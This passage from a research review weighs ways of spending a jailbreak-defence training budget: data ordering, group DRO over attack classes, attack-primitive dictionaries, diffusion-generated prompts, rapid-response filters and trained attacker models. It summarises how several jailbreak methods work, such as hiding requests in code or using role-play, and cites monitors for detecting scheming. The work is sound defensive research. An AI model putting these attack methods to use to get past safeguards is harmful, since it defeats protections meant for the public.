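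Ordering may also reduce the number of examples a developer needs. With 75% of the pairs, Staged-Competence did at least as well as standard DPO with all of them on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. With 50%, it still did better on Llama but did worse on Qwen. These comparisons used one run each, so they may be unreliable. With all the data, Qwen gave harmful answers to 4.0% of requests in that run, but to 13.3% on average in the main experiment, which used a slightly smaller training set.

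### Training against unfavourable answers

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) applied risk measures to preference training set up as a game between a model and a copy of itself. Both answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates which answer people would choose. Ordinary training maximizes the model's expected chance of winning. Their version uses CVaR or an exponential rule like the one in WARDEN to give more weight to the opponent's answers that the model does badly against.

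The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF for training. The model's answer counted as a win only if a judge preferred it to the other answer and it was also safer. The table gives the average win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts, for four kinds of test prompt.

| Training | Random | Safety and helpfulness conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected win rate | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
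| Exponential weights, strong | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| Exponential weights, moderate | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

Only the strong exponential weights improved all four. CVaR over the worst 12.5% of the opponent's answers did worse on random prompts than CVaR over the worst 25%, so a narrower focus during training didn't produce a better worst case in the test. The test had 100 samples, and the reported uncertainty on random prompts is about ten points, as large as the biggest gain. The ordinary version appears to have used one opponent answer per step, while estimating a risk measure takes several, so the extra sampling may explain part of the difference.

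Horwitz and colleagues also trained two versions with group DRO, grouping prompts by severity of harm. Both beat ordinary training on the severity-based test prompts but fell a few points short of the models trained on unfavourable answers. These versions come closest to weighting predefined classes of harmful prompts in language-model training. However, their groups describe the harm rather than the attack, and the tests compared ordinary answers without jailbreak attempts.

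### The experiment nobody has published

None of these studies compared weights on attack classes.

| Study | What the method weights or orders | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Single examples within a batch | Success of four attacks |
| Chen and colleagues | Two groups, by whether later training erases them | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
| Yang and colleagues | Harm categories | Helpfulness, and safety by category |
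| Kumar and colleagues | Single pairs, by difficulty | Harmful answers and success of five attacks |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Opponent's answers, or severity of harm | Win rates, including the worst prompts |

No published experiment appears to have applied group DRO to jailbreak classes with a fixed budget of examples. A useful experiment would vary the number of examples in each class independently of their weight. It could divide 6,000 examples among six attack classes, either equally or by the worst-class rule. Each division would be used to train three versions of the model, one with the plain mean, one with group DRO over attack classes, and one with WARDEN's weights on single examples. A seventh version would use group DRO with randomly shuffled class labels. If shuffled labels worked as well as real ones, the benefit of group DRO would come from uneven weighting rather than from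 knowing the classes.

Suitable labels already exist for some attacks. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) introduces Egida, a dataset that covers 27 safety topics and 20 jailbreak styles. With both labels, the experimenter could balance the topics within each attack class, so that a class doesn't look hard just because its requests cover difficult topics.

Training should stop before the model fits every example, or the class weights may have no effect. The experimenter would also choose each method's settings on separate attacks, with the same cap on over-refusal for every method.

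The tests would need fresh attacks against each trained model, and an attack's settings matter as well as its class. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a jailbreak that hides requests in code. Its success rate against Claude-2 rose from 24% to 74% when the attacker switched from Python to Go. The experimenter should therefore fix several settings for each attack in advance and report the average success rate, the success rate for the worst class, and how often at least one attempt succeeds.

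Forty requests per method would be too few to reliably detect a fall in one class's success rate from 30% to 20%. The chance of detecting it would be less than one in five, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 290 requests per method. Training each of the seven versions three times, and testing each run on a different 100 requests, would give 300 requests per version and also show how much results vary between runs.

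Running GCG once on all those requests would take about 1,260 hours on one A100 at the speed Dékány and colleagues report. The WARDEN experiments took at least 1,162 GPU hours in total, so an academic group could run a comparison of this size.

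## More examples, more kinds of attack, or a reserve for new ones

A developer can divide a budget only among known attack classes, but the worst class may be one that no training set contains. To prepare for it, the developer can spend the budget on more examples of known attacks and rely on robustness carrying over to new ones, spend it on more kinds of attack, or hold part of it back until a new class appears.

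### Volume and variety in Egida

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* compares adding more training examples with adding more attack styles, by training models on some styles and testing them on others. The researchers collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public sources and sorted them by hand into 27 topics. They then rewrote each request in 20 jailbreak styles taken from earlier work. The resulting dataset, Egida, has 61,830 prompts, including the plain requests.

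The training set has eleven styles and the test set has nine, and the topics are divided in the same way. The test styles are not entirely new, because one comes from ReNeLLM, a method that hides requests inside a writing or coding task and also supplied two of the training styles. Seven of the other eight are variants from a single source, so the average over test styles mostly measures resistance to that source.

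The researchers used DPO to train four models that already had safety training, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They trained each model only on prompts it had answered unsafely, between 2,153 and 6,410 per model. Attack success on the test set fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came within the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving roughly in proportion to the number of examples. The longest runs cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

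They then trained on subsets with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 styles, where the twelfth is presumably the plain request. Adding styles lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly. Adding examples had a stronger effect, but more examples in one style also means more different harmful requests. The result therefore favours adding new requests over new styles, and doesn't support adding near-copies of the same prompt.

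Success rates varied much more between attack styles than between topics. The hardest styles differed from model to model, even within a family, so tests on one model are again a poor guide to which styles are hardest for another.

Larger training sets also caused over-refusal in some models. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, the larger Llama model's refusal rate rose above 20% with close to 4,000 examples. When the researchers added data from other sources to reach 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama refused up to 35% of these prompts and 70% of an especially difficult subset. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an answer that apologizes and then helps may be counted as a refusal. Mixing in ordinary preference data did not solve the problem, because every mixture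 they tried made the models less safe.

### A dictionary of attack skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about variety. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tactics, such as posing as an academic. If so, a developer could prepare for unseen attacks by training on those tactics and their combinations.

They tested this with dictionary learning, which represents each item in a large collection as a mixture of a few basic elements. Suppose a vector $s$ represents one attack skill, and the vectors $d_j$ represent the dictionary's elements. In its standard form, the method looks for weights $c_j$ that minimize

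$$\Big\|s-\sum_j c_j d_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |c_j| .$$

The first term measures how badly the mixture reproduces the skill. The second penalizes non-zero weights, so most weights end up at zero. The method also adjusts the elements until they reproduce the whole collection well.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* used an automated pipeline to extract 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, then reduced them to about 397 elements, called primitives, each with a name and description written by a language model. For the main test, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary of primitives from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tried to reconstruct the skills in later ones. Each later skill needed only about five to seven primitives on average. The reconstructions explained later skills better as the dictionary covered more attacks, but the improvement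 eventually levelled off, which suggests that later papers added fewer new tactics.

Dabas and colleagues' training method, adversarial skill compositional training (ASCoT), rewrites harmful requests using several primitives at once. It made Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B more robust to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, while keeping over-refusal low. The trained open model also resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini. They conclude that covering more skills matters and that more data alone is not enough.

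Attacks are easier to reconstruct afterwards than to predict. Even a developer with the right dictionary of 397 primitives can't list the attacks to come, because there are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives. The case for ASCoT therefore depends on whether training on some combinations protects against the rest. With 6,000 examples of two primitives each, every primitive could appear about 30 times, but the examples would cover less than 8% of the possible pairs. ASCoT probably also works better against persuasion and role-play than against optimized suffixes, which often contain no tactic that anyone could describe in words.

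### Two ways of counting variety

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Egida counts templates and the dictionary counts skills. Two templates with different names may both use role-play, and one collection of persuasive paraphrases may contain dozens of tactics. Going from one template to twelve may therefore add few new skills.

*TRIDENT* (2025) isolates the effect of variety better by training three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests, either put in the past tense, rewritten by ReNeLLM, or disguised with many different tactics. The version trained on many tactics was the safest. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), 500 examples already gave strong robustness, but adding PAIR, PAP and a third type of jailbreak to the training data improved resistance to TAP and ReNeLLM, which the data didn't include. These additions also increased the number of examples,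 and TAP is closely related to PAIR, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

More varied training data doesn't reliably improve filters, the separate models that screen conversations for misuse. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more diverse training data consistently improved detection of scheming, but had little or a negative effect on detection of other unseen failures.

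A reasonable plan is to collect a few thousand examples first and then look for skills that the set lacks. The developer can check whether a new kind of attack adds anything by leaving it out of training and testing the model on it. If the model already resists the attack, adding examples of it is a poor use of the budget.

### Wider coverage from a diffusion model

Distributional adversarial training (DAT), developed by Hu and colleagues, fills gaps without anyone naming the missing skills. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can produce an answer from a prompt but can't easily produce a prompt from an answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Hu and colleagues give it the opening of a harmful answer and have it fill in prompts that could have led to that answer, a procedure called inpainting. They keep the most effective prompts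 and perturb their embeddings during training, as in CAT.

The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. Random respelling repeatedly changes a request's letters and capitalization until a version works. The version of MixAT here includes suffixes in training.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random respelling | Direct requests | Inpainting | At least one |
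|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B, diffusion prompts without perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

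DAT's large lead in the last column comes almost entirely from inpainting, the method that produced its training prompts. On the other four attacks, DAT was no better overall than MixAT. The results are strong evidence that earlier training did not cover a class of natural-sounding prompts and that DAT covers much of it, but they are weaker evidence about classes that neither method was trained on.

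In the same experiment, Hu and colleagues increased the number of different prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16. This lowered inpainting's success on Llama from 54% to 22%, while acceptance of harmless requests stayed near 40%. They kept the number of training updates the same, so the improvement came from new examples, not longer training. If the learning curve has no floor, these two points give an exponent $b$ of about 0.32. Halving the success rate would then take more than eight times as many prompts.

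Choosing effective prompts mattered as much as having many. A model trained on the 16 most effective of 1,000 candidate prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 least effective. A model trained on a single highly effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the average loss on real harmful prompts differs from the loss on generated ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ bounds the loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generator's distribution of prompts is from the real one. This is why a better generator should help, but the theorem gives developers no usable guarantee. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for attacks that don't exist yet, and DAT removes the cut-offs, which leaves its loss unbounded.

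### Adapting a filter after the first attack

A developer can also wait for a new attack and respond quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with a filter that reads each prompt before the main model does. Their best method works as follows:

1. Observe one or more successful jailbreaks that use a new strategy.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 variants that apply the strategy to other harmful requests.
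3. Fine-tune the filter on the variants together with ordinary prompts.
4. Set the blocking threshold so that the system refuses no more ordinary prompts than before.

The tests covered six attack strategies and three protected models. With one example of each strategy, attack success fell by 99.6% on new prompts using the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as a different cipher. Without the generated variants, the average success rate over both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 variants. Peng and colleagues repeated the available examples to keep every training set the same size, so this improvement also came from new examples rather than extra weight on old ones.

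However, they fixed the altered versions in advance, while a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until it passes the updated filter. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a filter that almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted to it.

Later work has mostly tried to make the updates continuous. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023 by date. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels lowered the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This works only while attacks change gradually, because a filter can't correctly label an attack it doesn't recognize. To catch unfamiliar attacks, they attach the suspicious part of a prompt to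 known harmful questions and check whether the model answers them. This caught some attacks the retrained filter had missed.

*Membrane* (2026) describes a filter that updates its memory of attacks while in use, with a second model reviewing its decisions. Compared with a frozen copy, it lowered attack success by 39.4 points for PAP, 18.8 for PAIR and 13.5 for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that accumulates strategies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that also learns from live traffic. It updates after a confirmed failure, which can be either a new form of jailbreak or a new category of harm.

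### Looking for new attacks before anyone else does

Developers can train a model to find new attack strategies instead of waiting for real attackers to reveal them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) start such a model with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from ten jailbreak papers. After each failure, the attacking model analyses what went wrong and proposes another strategy, and it trains on its successes. The defending model then trains to refuse the successful prompts, and the cycle repeats.

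Wang and colleagues tested the attacker and defender on 100 new requests, allowing eight attempts at each. Training the attacker raised its success rate from 55% to 73%, and retraining the defender cut it to 4%. In the second round, the attacker's success rate rose only to 9%, and further defender training lowered it to 7%. That last change is two requests out of 100, so it could easily be chance.

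Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of the attacker's successful strategies in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when technical and hypothetical framings became the most common. A developer who set permanent class weights based on the first round would have given fiction and role-play too much weight for the second.

Resistance to attacks from outside this loop was less predictable. One published attack that was not among the ten starting papers succeeded on every request at first, on 96% after the first round and on 38% after the second. A defender can therefore block nearly all the attacks generated by the model it trains against and still be vulnerable to an attack that model never produced.

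### Fixed and trained attackers

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) shows how much a test with fixed prompts can miss. It compares two ways of training a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same reasoning and answer to both. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts at the last few tokens before its response, where the text is identical.

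Both methods used about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests and 100 harmless prompts. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The table gives attack success in percent, first for fixed prompts and then for the trained attacker.

| Model | No defense | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 94 | 0.0 / 1 | 4.5 / 1 |
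| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 100 | 18.4 / 30 | 0.0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 100 | 51.0 / 36 | 2.4 / 14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 88 | 14.3 / 57 | 11.2 / 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 97 | 0.0 / 15.3 | 1.0 / 0 |

The two numbers in a cell aren't directly comparable, because the trained attacker made 40 attempts per request. Comparing defenses against the same attacker is fairer. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT and ACT performed almost the same against fixed prompts, but the trained attacker succeeded on 15% of requests with BCT and none with ACT.

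The gap was wider for prompt injection. On one benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 0.7% of the time with ACT and 2.5% with BCT. A trained attacker with eight attempts succeeded on 59% of examples with ACT and 94% with BCT. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT was better against the fixed attacks, but ACT was better against the trained attacker.

These attackers still try only a limited range of attacks. The jailbreak attacker writes natural-language rewordings, much like the training pairs, so suffixes or other attack classes might succeed where it failed. ACT also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points. Even so, a developer deciding what to train on next should use part of the test budget for attackers trained against the current model, since fixed prompts can make the model look safe against an attack class too early.

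### How much to hold back

A small model can show what determines the size of a reserve. Suppose a developer has $N$ examples to buy and holds back $m$ of them. Success on the known attacks is $(N-m)^{-b}$. With probability $\rho$, a new class appears at the start of the year, as common as all the known attacks together. It succeeds at rate $p_0$ until the developer responds, after a share $\tau$ of the year, and at rate $m^{-b}$ afterwards. Relative to the number of known attacks, the expected number of successes is

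$$(N-m)^{-b}+\rho\big[\tau p_0+(1-\tau)m^{-b}\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$\frac{m}{N-m}=\big(\rho(1-\tau)\big)^{1/(b+1)}.$$

This is the average rule with $\pi_k$ replaced by the new class's expected frequency after the response. The table uses $N = 1{,}000$, $b = 0.5$ and $p_0 = 50\%$.

| Chance of a new class | Response time | Examples held back | Success on known attacks | New class after response | New class, average over the year |
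|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 days | 382 | 4.0% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 6 months | 284 | 3.7% | 5.9% | 28.0% |
| 10% | 10 days | 175 | 3.5% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 6 months | 120 | 3.4% | 9.1% | 29.6% |

Spending the whole budget at once would lower the success rate of known attacks only to 3.2%. Because returns diminish, holding back a reserve gives up little protection against those attacks, and even a 10% chance of a new class justifies a moderate reserve. The model also overstates the lost protection, since the developer can still spend an unused reserve on known classes later.

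Response time affects total harm much more than the size of the reserve. With a six-month delay, 25 of the 28 points in the second row come from attacks before the response. Broader training before release could reduce those 25 points by lowering $p_0$, so broader training and a faster response are partial substitutes. A ten-point reduction in $p_0$ would lower the new class's yearly average by five points if the response took six months, but by only 0.3 points if it took ten days.

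The developer can use past attacks to estimate how often new classes appear. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method for predicting unseen species, divides the number of classes observed exactly once by the total number of observations. If 400 logged jailbreaks include eight that resemble no others, the next one has about a 2% chance of belonging to a new class. At 50 jailbreaks a month, the monthly chance of at least one new class is about 64%. The estimate assumes that attackers keep using the same mix of methods, so it becomes unreliable after a major change to the model or its defenses.

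A reserve also has to cover monitoring as well as examples, because the developer must notice a new attack before responding to it. The response time includes the time before anyone notices. If the developer responds by retraining the model, that may take a complete run, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, who restart from the original model each round to limit forgetting. Updating a filter first and retraining the model later would shorten the delay.

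Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little damage or when an attacker needs access to the model for a long time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relies partly on the second condition. It assumes that someone seeking help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic could often adjust its filters within one to ten days, soon enough to interrupt such a project if it noticed the jailbreak early. Flaws that required a new kind of defense could take weeks to months to fix, as long as the project itself.

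The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little guidance. A reserve can't help then, because an attacker who keeps retrying may get the answer within minutes. For requests where one answer could do serious damage, the developer should spend the money before release, on wider coverage and on attackers trained against the model.
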